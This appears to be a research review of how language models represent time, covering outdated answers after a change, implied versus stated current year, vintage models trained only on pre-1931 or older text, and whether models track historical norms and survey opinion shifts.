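A model that answered in proportion to all the documents would advise delay 85% of the time with the long cutoff and 98% with the short one. A model that always gave the most frequent advice would never recommend starting early. A model that answered in proportion to the documents from after the change, assuming that the parent's question also came after it, would recommend an early start 75% of the time with either cutoff. If it always gave the most frequent advice from that later period instead, it would recommend an early start every time.

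A real model may fall between these two, because it has to infer the period from the wording when a question has no date. Let *w* be the probability it assigns to the later period. None of the earlier documents contains the new advice, so the probability of an answer in favour of starting early is 0.75 × *w*. If *w* equals the later documents' share of the text, 20%, the result is the 15% in the table. The new advice becomes the more likely answer only if *w* exceeds two-thirds. A phrase such as "as of 2026" could raise *w* well above that level, and old-fashioned vocabulary could lower it.

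With the short cutoff, the later documents are only 2.4% of the text, so the model is even more likely to assume that an undated question comes from the past. It also has just 150 examples from which to learn that the new advice goes with the later date. Undated pages make that connection even harder to learn. If a crawler collects a 2001 leaflet again in 2020, and nothing on the page gives its age, the model may treat the leaflet's advice as current.

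What a model learns depends on more than the number of documents that give each piece of advice. A model may learn more from one article explaining that doctors used to advise waiting, and that a trial then proved them wrong, than from a hundred pages that only tell parents when to start. The article contains both pieces of advice, their order and the reason for the change. But even a model that took perfect account of dates could still have only out-of-date knowledge.

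### Models that know of a change but answer from before it

A recent reform in Vietnam is a real case much like the invented one. On July 1, 2025, the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all its districts, which changed the official form of every address. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on the new map. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it correctly named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganisation. At least 20 models passed.

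Most of these 20 models didn't use what they had learned about the new provinces unless the question prompted them to. When asked only which province an old address was in, 14 of them gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Nearly all of them did better when the question opened with "as of" and a recent month and year, and six then answered every question correctly. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the old map may dominate the answers because so much older text describes it, as in the invented example, but they did not examine any training data.

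A model may give an outdated answer even when its training data includes newer information. *Set the Clock* (2024) found that models such as Llama 2, whose training data ended in 2022, mostly answered time-sensitive questions with knowledge from about 2019, and that further tuning could make them use newer knowledge. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), Hossain, Saha and colleagues tested four base models on 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. When a model could produce the newer name, it still preferred the older one in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a date to the question reversed the preference in 61% to 81% of those cases.

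These rates are far lower than in the Vietnamese test, perhaps because many of the offices had changed hands years before the models' cutoffs, so plenty had been written about the new holders. Hossain and colleagues also suspect that models favour older facts because those facts appear more often in their training data, but they tested this only indirectly.

The position of the date also matters. Many chatbot operators put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen tried this with 12 models whose step-by-step reasoning was switched off, and ten still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers. Putting the date in the question worked better. When the models could also reason before answering, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

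The wording of the rest of the question also affected the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 usually followed the old map when the address used old district names, but it gave the new province first when the question used the ward's new name. Following the old map may be reasonable, since someone who mentions an abolished district could be asking about that map. Similarly, a parent who asks about peanut in an old leaflet's terms could get the leaflet's advice, even from a model that can give the current advice.

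Giving a model the date can also make it overcorrect. Phan and Nguyen also asked about parts of Vietnam that had stayed in the same province. When given a recent date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, placed some of these in neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on these questions fell by about 20 percentage points. Similarly, a model told that it is 2026 might call a current norm outdated. A tester who asked only about norms that had changed would mistake this overcorrection for knowledge.

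### The year a model implies and the year it states

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer to what year a model assumes it is when nobody tells it. They measured this in two ways. To find the implied year, they gave a model the words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years, and compared the probability of a past verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The implied year is the first for which the present and future verbs are together more likely than the past ones. To find the stated year, they asked the model for the current year in ten different ways.

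Across 13 base models, the implied year was off by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months, from the date the training data ended. Four models were exactly right, six were one year early, two were two years early, and one was a year late. The table also gives the month whose version of Wikipedia each model predicted best, using Cheng and colleagues' method.

| Base models | Training data ends | Implied year | Best-predicted Wikipedia |
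|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, Pythia-1.4B, GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | early 2023 | 2022 | early 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | early 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | December 2023 | 2022 | November 2020 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |
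| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |

The dates estimated from Wikipedia miss the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years, and van Adrichem and colleagues present verb tense as the better way to estimate when the data ends. But the two methods can disagree, because the Wikipedia test measures which version of one source a model learned best. For example, OLMo2-7B chooses verb tenses as if the year were 2024, but it predicts the 2018 version of Wikipedia better than any later version.

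A model's factual answers are also out of date. The researchers asked the two OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before tuning, the models gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer to 81%. After supervised fine-tuning, they declined to answer more than half the time, and 25% of their responses were current.

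The developers of the OLMo2 models trained them first on a broad collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. After the first stage, the implied year was 2021 for the smaller model and 2022 for the larger one. It rose by two years in both models during the second stage. To see whether the text accounted for this rise, the researchers counted how often each year appeared with each verb tense in the two collections. The year implied by these counts also rose, from 2020 to 2024 by the stricter count.

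The year the models stated, by contrast, made little sense until supervised fine-tuning. Before that, their answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, and the smaller model's varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterwards, both models answered 2023 to every version of the question. To find out why, the researchers repeated the smaller model's fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a year, the model consistently answered 2021, so learning to follow instructions was enough to make it settle on one answer. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223, so the examples determined which year it gave.

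The two years also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations of OLMo2-7B, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, that controlled the tense of the next verb. The direction was at the last token of the year. When they took the value along this direction from a prompt about one year and inserted it into a prompt about another, the model used the tense that suited the first year. Four-digit numbers that weren't dates also worked, at least in the model's early layers, so the direction may respond to anything that looks like a year.

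To study how a model produces the year it states, researchers switched off small parts of the network and observed which ones affected the answer. The important parts differed between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and the first word of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. They found no process shared by all the ways of asking, and none shared between stating the year and choosing a verb tense.

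### Why a prompt changes one year and hardly the other

The researchers next tried to change the stated and implied years together by adding "The current year is [year]" to the system prompt, using each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned with such prompts stated the requested year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched in only 1.7% of cases. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, even when the prompt gave the year as 1900.

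Their explanation is that a model learns the stated year late, as an answer to a question, and can replace it with whatever year the prompt supplies. The implied year comes from how years and verbs are connected in very many training sentences, and one line in a prompt does little to weaken that connection. The other methods they tried support this. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years moved the stated year almost anywhere, but the implied year matched the target in only one of eight cases. In the others, it came close only when the target was near the original year. Editing the model's parameters directly could move the implied year to within six years of each of the eight targets. But those edits left the stated year at 2022 or 2023, and separate edits aimed at the stated year barely moved the implied one.

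Results varied more among larger models from other developers. With the year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B always stated the requested year, and its implied year matched in 53% of cases, the highest share of any model tested. Gemma-3-27B's stated and implied years each matched the requested year only about 30% of the time. Prompting may therefore affect the implied year more in some large models than in OLMo2-1B, though it was unreliable in all of them.

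This study's prompts were about years, not what people should do, so it can't show which period's norms a model applies. But it does give a reason not to rely on the date a model states. A chatbot that correctly answers "2026" may have read the year in its system prompt, while its advice on peanuts may still follow the most common advice in its training text. Putting a new date in the system prompt may change the year the chatbot gives without changing its advice.

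A date in the prompt may change a model's answers about norms more easily than it changes the model's verb tense. Nearly every sentence has a tense, but only a tiny part of the training text discusses feeding peanut to babies, so the connection between the year and the advice may be much weaker. The Vietnamese provinces may be a closer comparison, since a date in the question usually did change those answers. Researchers could settle this by asking about the same practice under different dates and comparing the verdicts. They could also use attitude surveys to test which period a model's opinions resemble when the prompt doesn't name a year.

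### Asking a model to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier

Besides giving the model a new date, a prompt can tell it to ignore everything it learned after a certain year. If models could do this, anyone could easily find out what a chatbot would have told parents in 2005. Most of the research, however, aims to test forecasting on past events, where a model that has already learned the outcome has an unfair advantage.

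*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o could follow an instruction to answer as if their training data ended at an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time for questions about a fact that had changed. One of these concerned a rule, whether women could compete in Olympic shooting, with a cutoff of 1956. It worked about 70% of the time for words whose meaning had changed, but only about 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer without being mentioned in the question. For example, a model given a cutoff before 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff.

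Feeding advice is more like the Olympics question. A model that answers as if it had no information about the peanut trial may deny that the trial took place, which is easy, but still recommend introducing peanuts early because of it.

Models trained to reason at length did better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. But telling an ordinary model to reason can make it do worse. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a filtered set of the same questions. With a plain instruction, the model chose the right answer 50.5% of the time. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut this to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events. When the model instead restated its cutoff in a sentence and then recalled a relevant fact with its date, it was right 66.4% of the time.

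Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever happened, and varied how long before each event the pretended cutoff fell. The plain instruction succeeded 67% of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. On these simpler questions, step-by-step reasoning helped, and restating the cutoff and recalling a dated fact raised the success rate further, to about 90%. If norms behave similarly, a model should be better at answering as if it were 1999 than as if it were the year before the peanut trial.

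But a changed answer doesn't prove that the model has set aside its later knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and telling them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some of the events happened before every model's real cutoff, and the rest happened after every model's cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the forecasts should have been about equally accurate for both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy.

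Even if the later questions were harder, a comparison of two models makes it unlikely that difficulty is the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 forecast much better than GPT-5.1 on the same questions about late 2024. Its training text covered most of that period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about.

Li and colleagues found that about 98% of the models' written reasoning on the earlier questions didn't mention anything after the pretended cutoff, yet the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge. Models trained to reason mentioned later events slightly less often but had a larger remaining gap. The models' success on the Olympics-style questions is compatible with this result because the two tests measure different things. A model can pick the answer that fits the pretended date and still be influenced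 by what it knows when it has to choose a probability.

A model's hindsight could be mistaken for an understanding of the reasons behind a norm. For example, a model answering as if it were 2005 might add that the evidence for delay was thin, but only because its training data covered the trial that later overturned the advice.

A model can still have knowledge tied to particular dates. Like a historian, it can report what doctors advised in 2012 even if it has also learned what they advise now. But to find out what it would have concluded without the later evidence, researchers have to keep that evidence out of its training text.

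## Models trained only on text from before a norm changed

Some researchers keep later evidence out by training a new model from scratch only on text up to a particular date. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls this a vintage model in *Vintage Large Language Models*, and says the date could be 2019, 1900 or even AD 200. Such a model can't repeat a norm that nobody had written down by then. If it still reaches that norm from reasons people already had, repetition can't explain the result.

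### What an old cutoff can rule out

A model's failure to reach the later norm would be harder to interpret than a success. The model may be too weak to reason well about anything, or the evidence that later changed people's minds may not have existed yet. A model with a 2013 cutoff that declined to recommend giving peanut to infants early would have been right, because the LEAP trial's results were not yet available.

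A model's endorsement of a later norm counts as a success only if that norm was missing from its training text. Many norms have supporters in print long before most people accept them. Text from before 1930 includes writing by campaigners for birth control as well as by their opponents, so a model trained on it could favour contraception by repeating the campaigners. This problem is hard to avoid, because the better the reasons for a norm were before the cutoff, the more likely it is that someone had already published the conclusion.

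Researchers could get around this by supplying the missing evidence themselves. They could give a model with a 2013 cutoff the allergy rates from the LEAP trial, leave out the conclusions and ask what parents should do. They would also have to search the training text for earlier suggestions that eating peanut protects babies, since the researchers who planned the trial already suspected it. (Invented norms avoid the search, because no text can contain them.)

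### Building a model from old text

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published through 1930.

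All of this text began on paper, so software had to transcribe it from scans. Older transcription programs make many errors. In the team's experiments, a model trained on text from these programs performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcribers make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts, which would expose the model to information from after its cutoff.

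The team also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture as talkie, trained with the same amount of computation but on modern web pages. Comparing talkie with a commercial chatbot would mix up the effects of the text's age and the model's size, and the twin removes most of that problem. The twin did better than talkie on standard tests of knowledge, though the gap roughly halved once the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that transcription errors and a different mix of subjects explain the remaining gap.

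If talkie failed to reason its way to a later norm, a researcher could give the twin an equally unfamiliar problem. If the twin also failed, the likely cause would be that models of this size reason poorly, regardless of when their training text was written.

An experiment with computer code gives some idea of how weak vintage models are. Levine and colleagues showed them several short programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after the cutoff, and asked them to write new ones. Given a hundred attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, all with single lines or small changes to an example. In the team's best case, the prompt contained a function that moved each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote one that moved them back by changing a plus sign to a minus. So a vintage model can use information its training text couldn't have contained, as the peanut experiment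 would require, but so far only in very simple ways.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, chose an earlier cutoff. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. The team removed later additions to the scans, such as library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and built the model's list of tokens from the old text alone to keep out modern vocabulary. Both teams then tuned their models to answer questions, which can also introduce modern habits.

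### Measuring surprise at the cutoff

A vintage model should find descriptions of later events improbable. Levine and colleagues tested this on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the New York Times, and Luo and colleagues on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia timelines. Both teams call the measure "surprisingness" and express it in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln(*p*) ÷ (ln 2 × *B*)

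*p* is the probability that the model assigns to the whole description, and *B* is the description's length in bytes, which for plain English is about the number of characters. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result into bits. Dividing by *B* allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens.

The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. That difference makes a 100-character description of a later event more than 100 billion times less probable. The average for the base version of talkie rose from 1.138 to 1.605 after its cutoff. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, had no such rise across twentieth-century events. Its average fell slightly for more recent decades, probably because its training text covers them better. It rose from 0.855 to 1.214 after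 Llama's 2023 cutoff, though only 38 events were that recent.

The rise in surprise at the cutoff is good evidence that most later text is missing, but it doesn't date the cutoff precisely. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, measured surprise in a classical Chinese model whose training text was meant to stop at 1840. The rise was gradual and began well before 1840, because the court chronicles that supplied most of the recent text ended in 1820. When Liu added later court records to the training text of a smaller model, the rise shrank. As with the modern models in the previous section, the effective cutoff depended on which sources the training text included.

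A model's surprise at a text is also a poor way to detect new norms. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918 and measured how improbable later vocabulary was to them, in bits per byte. For the largest model, the initials of the Soviet secret police scored 8.17, but the Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. Most new norms are like the second phrase. "A married woman may take a paid job" contains no word that a reader in 1850 would have found strange, so a model could assign it a fairly high probability whether or not its training text approved of the idea.

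### How later text gets in

Old documents often contain newer writing, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of the model could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

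An early version of TypewriterLM, which had a 1913 cutoff, correctly dated the American Civil Rights Act to 1964 and described it as having abolished segregation. Luo and colleagues traced the probable source to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue gave the year the series began, 1789, so volumes from the 1960s or later passed the filter. If somebody had asked this model whether segregation was wrong, a good answer might have looked like moral reasoning from 1913 but come from a later volume of the journal.

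To look for more leaks, the team asked several vintage models about 1,744 of the events and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the year and added something true that wasn't in the question. No model did this for more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff. But the models also recalled little from before their cutoffs. The tuned talkie answered correctly for 34.5% of those events and the best version of TypewriterLM for 6.2%. A model that can't recall most of the history it was trained on could have absorbed a good deal of later history without showing it. Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values would be particularly hard to detect, because a tester would have to elicit and judge specific answers about them.

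Dating texts can fail badly, as it did for the first version of Liu's Chinese model. The open collections of classical Chinese give no publication dates, so Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Most of the text predated 1644, but twentieth-century material was scattered through it. Liu rebuilt the collection, then searched it for signs of later writing that the filters had not checked for. The search still found some, and none of them had shown up in the surprise measurements.

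| Model | Training text | Parameters | Examples of later material |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 260 billion tokens of English, before 1931 | 13 billion | Details of the Second World War and the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 3.1 billion words of Polish, 1800–1918 | 47 to 349 million | Translations of Proust from the late 1930s |
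| Lüshi-1840 | 1.28 billion characters of classical Chinese, before 1840 | 983 million | Notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic |

A researcher studying a norm would have to search the training text for that specific norm, because a general test of the cutoff could easily miss it.

### What vintage models write about norms

The Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their sources. When Kocur gave two of them a phrase that newspapers of the time used to introduce articles about Jews in Galicia, both continued it like an antisemitic column. The smaller model produced a stock hostile stereotype, while the larger one imitated the tone of a population study, with invented and contradictory statistics.

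That prompt invited prejudice, so Kocur also tried prompts from documents that named no group. Of the largest model's 2,577 continuations, 320 (about 12%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, but 32 is too small a sample for a reliable rate. Five modern language models rated an earlier selection, but their ratings disagreed too much to be useful, with the highest rate more than six times the lowest.

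Since these are base models, a hostile continuation shows that such writing was common after similar openings in the training text, but not what the model would output if asked how people ought to treat their neighbours.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking for a moral verdict. It turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and women in high political office. The models had to complete each sentence by calling the practice good or bad in some way and giving a reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and talkie gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve. In talkie's completions, the death penalty was justifiable because no punishment was too severe for murder, spanking a child prevented worse behaviour, and interracial marriages failed because racial differences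 disturbed their harmony.

The contrast partly depends on the method. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose one. They also had no polls from before 1930 to check talkie against. Talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight items taken from Gallup polls, only one more than expected by chance. Some of those polls were taken decades after the cutoff, when opinion might have changed. The old text also overrepresents people who could write and get published, so Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie's answers as the views of people in 1930.

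The reasons talkie gave don't show how it reached its verdicts. The researchers obtained each verdict first, then asked the model to complete a sentence explaining it. Across 25 attempts at each item, most verdicts had a clear majority, but the reasons were almost never the same twice. We would expect this if the model repeated a common verdict and then wrote a reason to fit it, although a person might also word the same reason differently each time. The researchers then picked one answer for each item and rejected any whose reason was incoherent or circular, so the published examples look more thoughtful than a random selection would.

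### Arguing with a model from the past

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment to change people's minds about history. Most of their 240 participants initially thought that people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than they do now. Half of the participants talked to talkie and the other half to GPT-5.5. On average, the conversations with talkie removed this impression of decline, while those with GPT-5.5 hardly affected it.

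Some participants also tried to change talkie's verdicts by arguing with it. They asked whether women were equal to men and whether all races were equal, and then pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but not for particular groups. This is a good argument to try on a vintage model because it relies on a principle already present in the model's answers and needs no evidence from after the training cutoff. The researchers read the conversations but did not measure whether the verdicts changed.

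No published study appears to have tested this directly by arguing with a vintage model about a norm that later changed and measuring whether its verdict changed for the right reasons. Such a study would need to guard against a model that gives in to any insistent argument. The researchers could argue just as insistently for something that was wrong in 1930 and still is, such as cheating a business partner. If talkie changed its verdict on both, its new verdict on women's work would be no evidence of reasoning. They could also compare a relevant argument with an irrelevant one of the same length and tone, and then test whether the model applied the principle it had accepted to a group that nobody had mentioned.

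Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used historical models to study moral change in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems trained on present-day opinions would entrench present-day moral errors. They collected text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to make two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and scored each model's answers to moral questionnaires on 19 dimensions. In one of their tests, an algorithm receives the preferences of successive centuries and scores higher the closer its values come to those of later centuries.

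The team made these models by training Meta's Llama 3 further on old text, so they were not vintage models. Llama 3 had already learned from the modern web, including many statements that slavery is wrong. If its thirteenth-century version had objected to serfdom, nobody could have told whether the objection was based on medieval or modern reasons.

An algorithm could also do well on the prediction test without grasping the reasons for a change. If it detected that religious values had weakened from one century to the next, it could score well by continuing the trend. The test scores closeness to later values as progress, but norms can also change for the worse, as they did in German medicine under the Nazis. To test whether an algorithm grasps reasons, researchers would have to check why it predicted a change as well as whether the change occurred.

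Yakura and colleagues suggest a better-controlled experiment, in which researchers would continue training the same 1930 model up to 1950 in two ways, once on ordinary text and once on text that leaves out the Second World War. They propose it to study how people respond to the two models, but it could also show whether learning about the war changed a model's verdicts on, say, racial equality. Nearly everything written in those years refers to the war, so researchers would have to construct the second collection artificially, and no historical record could confirm that the resulting model's answers were realistic.

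### Modern models asked to speak from the past

Training a model only on old text is expensive, and the resulting models still reason poorly. It would be easier to ask a modern chatbot to answer as someone from 1914. To do this well, the chatbot would have to keep the norms of 1914 separate from its own, so its mistakes are some evidence of how it stores both sets of norms.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A separate program, trained to estimate when prose was written, placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples of the older style instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the period's style closely but wrote less coherently.

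The researchers then chose 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently, such as the cause of the disease beriberi or the character of non-European peoples, and wrote questions answerable from the passages. Experts judged 64% of GPT-4o's answers plausible for 1914. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the figure was 48%, rising to 80% after further training on about 200 of the passages. When other experts saw three models' answers beside the real passage, they picked the real passage 56% of the time and the further-trained model's answer 30% of the time.

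Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the answers revealed later knowledge, for example by saying that something was "not yet known" in 1914. A writer in 1914 could not have listed what later generations would discover. The models had stored the right date for the discovery but still answered from a later standpoint, much as a model told to ignore the peanut trial may still give advice influenced by its result.

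Attitudes were harder to judge than facts. The experts agreed with one another on 79% of the answers, even after practice, and often had to do research before deciding. Underwood and colleagues ask, for example, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" If specialists can't settle this, an automatic test of a model's period norms will be hard to build.

Newer models do much better. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a kind of writer, because people of the same period disagreed. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would describe the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's book pointed out that Indians had founded a college long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of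 the wrong answers comes from a British government report of 1882, which gave Macaulay the credit.

One of the two comparisons the test allows is which of several ready-made answers a model assigns the highest probability. The base version of talkie favored the authentic answer on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions, against 18.2% for its modern twin. Since the two models have the same architecture and were trained with the same amount of computation, this is fairly direct evidence that old training text makes a model's predictions fit the period better, though the questions test style and knowledge as well as norms.

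The large commercial models score higher in the other comparison, where models write their own answers. On the tasks that call for an original passage, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, on a scale where authentic period answers average 90. The tuned talkie scored 32.9, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 26. The commercial models use the description of the writer. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its score on these tasks fell from 68 to 54.3.

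A model with an old cutoff can still confuse the norms of different decades within its training text. If it was trained on a century of text, it has to separate the norms of 1840 from those of 1920, just as a modern model has to separate the norms of 1920 from today's. Talkie's answers read on average as if written about 13 years after the date specified in the question, compared with four years for GPT-6 Astra.

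The best models' remaining errors are mostly the opposite of GPT-4o's. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate how much the past differed from the present. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people of the period would not have, and women are implausibly pious. Some models made a similar mistake with the Vietnamese provinces. Given a recent date, they moved places that the reform had not moved. A model that makes these errors has learned that a norm was different, but not how far it extended or who ignored it. This resembles dated knowledge more than an understanding of the reasons for the norm.

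But the models don't use everything they have learned when they write. When reasoning models were shown one of their own poor answers beside the authentic one, they chose the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time and could often explain what was wrong with their own. A model that imitates 1884 poorly may therefore be able to recognise more about the norms of 1884 than its writing suggests.

Underwood and colleagues suggest an experiment that doesn't ask the model for an imitation. A researcher could take advice from a 1910 book on manners and measure how the probability a model assigns to each sentence changes with the stated date, country or type of book. The results might show, for instance, that novels already treated some behavior as normal while etiquette books still condemned it. Underwood and colleagues think no model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

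## Whether models track changes in public attitudes

Historians of a period can disagree about which opinions were plausible at the time. Opinion surveys are a firmer test of models, because some have used the same questions in the same countries for decades. A researcher can ask a model how people in one country would have answered in a particular year, then compare its figures with the survey results.

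### Why one year is not enough

In 1996, about 7% of people surveyed in Bangladesh said that army rule was a good way to govern the country. By 2018 the figure was 39%. Both numbers come from the World Values Survey, an international project that has asked people about politics, religion and morals in seven rounds, or waves, since 1981.

A model might give the right survey figure for 2018 without knowing that opinion had changed since 1996. A tester can check this by asking about both years and changing only the year in the question, because a model that gives the same figure twice must be wrong at least once. The tester also needs questions on which opinion hardly changed, to catch a model that predicts change everywhere.

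The Bangladeshi figures also contradict the common assumption that public opinion grows more liberal over time. A model that relied on this assumption might describe support for army rule in Bangladesh as outdated, even though such support had become more than five times as common.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 10,360 pairs of survey questions. Each pair asks the same question about the same country in an earlier and a later year. The pairs cover 72 countries, with survey answers from 1985 to 2022. Their 408 questions come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which covers one subject a year and returns to each about every ten years. The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

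For each year, the model had to estimate the percentage of people who chose each possible answer. Asking only for the most common answer would have missed most of the changes, because that answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which opinion changed. For example, "very bad" was the most common Bangladeshi view of army rule in both years, although its share fell from 70.1% to 38.9%. A small shift in opinion can also change the most common answer. In the United States, the most common view of conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs changed from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, although the shares shifted by only a few percentage points.

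### Measuring how far opinion moved

Saha and colleagues compared two sets of percentages using the normalised Wasserstein distance. It takes the order of the answers into account, so a move from "very bad" to "very good" counts for more than a move from "very bad" to "fairly bad". The calculation for army rule in Bangladesh starts with running totals of the shares, from the top of the list down.

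| Is army rule a good or bad way to govern? | 1996 (%) | 2018 (%) | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last row doesn't count, because every running total ends at 100%. The distance is the mean of the other three gaps:

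(12.1 + 32.2 + 31.3) ÷ 3 = 25.2 percentage points, or about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1

The distance would be 0 if the answers had stayed the same and 1 if everyone had switched from one end of the scale to the other. The distance of 0.25 means that each person's answer moved, on average, about three-quarters of the way to the next option.

Two surveys of an unchanged population would also differ a little by chance. Saha and colleagues simulated this with samples of 500 people, the smallest size in their data, and got a typical distance of 0.016. They called opinion stable at a distance of 0.03 or less, and the change very strong at 0.20 or more. Opinion was stable in 2,607 pairs and changed very strongly in 390, including the Bangladeshi one.

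A model's prediction counted as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the real survey on the same measure. The two Bangladeshi surveys are 0.25 apart, so no single prediction can be accurate for both.

### Similar answers for different years

A model may fail on a pair because it has little information about the country at any date. To filter out such cases, the researchers asked each question without naming a year and compared the answer with every available survey. For each model, they kept the three-quarters of country and question combinations where this answer came closest to any one survey. That left 7,767 pairs per model.

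The table shows the range across the six models. The last column compares the distance between a model's two predictions with the distance between the two surveys. It leaves out pairs for which the model's predictions were identical.

| Change between surveys | Accurate for both years | Identical predictions | Share of the change predicted (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 54–80% | | |
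| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 44–66% | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 |
| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 23–37% | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 10–20% | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 |

The models made predictions in pairs, one for each survey year. When opinion had changed at least moderately between the surveys, both predictions were closer to the same survey in 80% to 87% of a model's pairs. Each prediction was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9% to 15% of pairs. Both predictions were closer to the older survey almost as often as both were closer to the newer one, so the predictions were not consistently closer to recent opinion.

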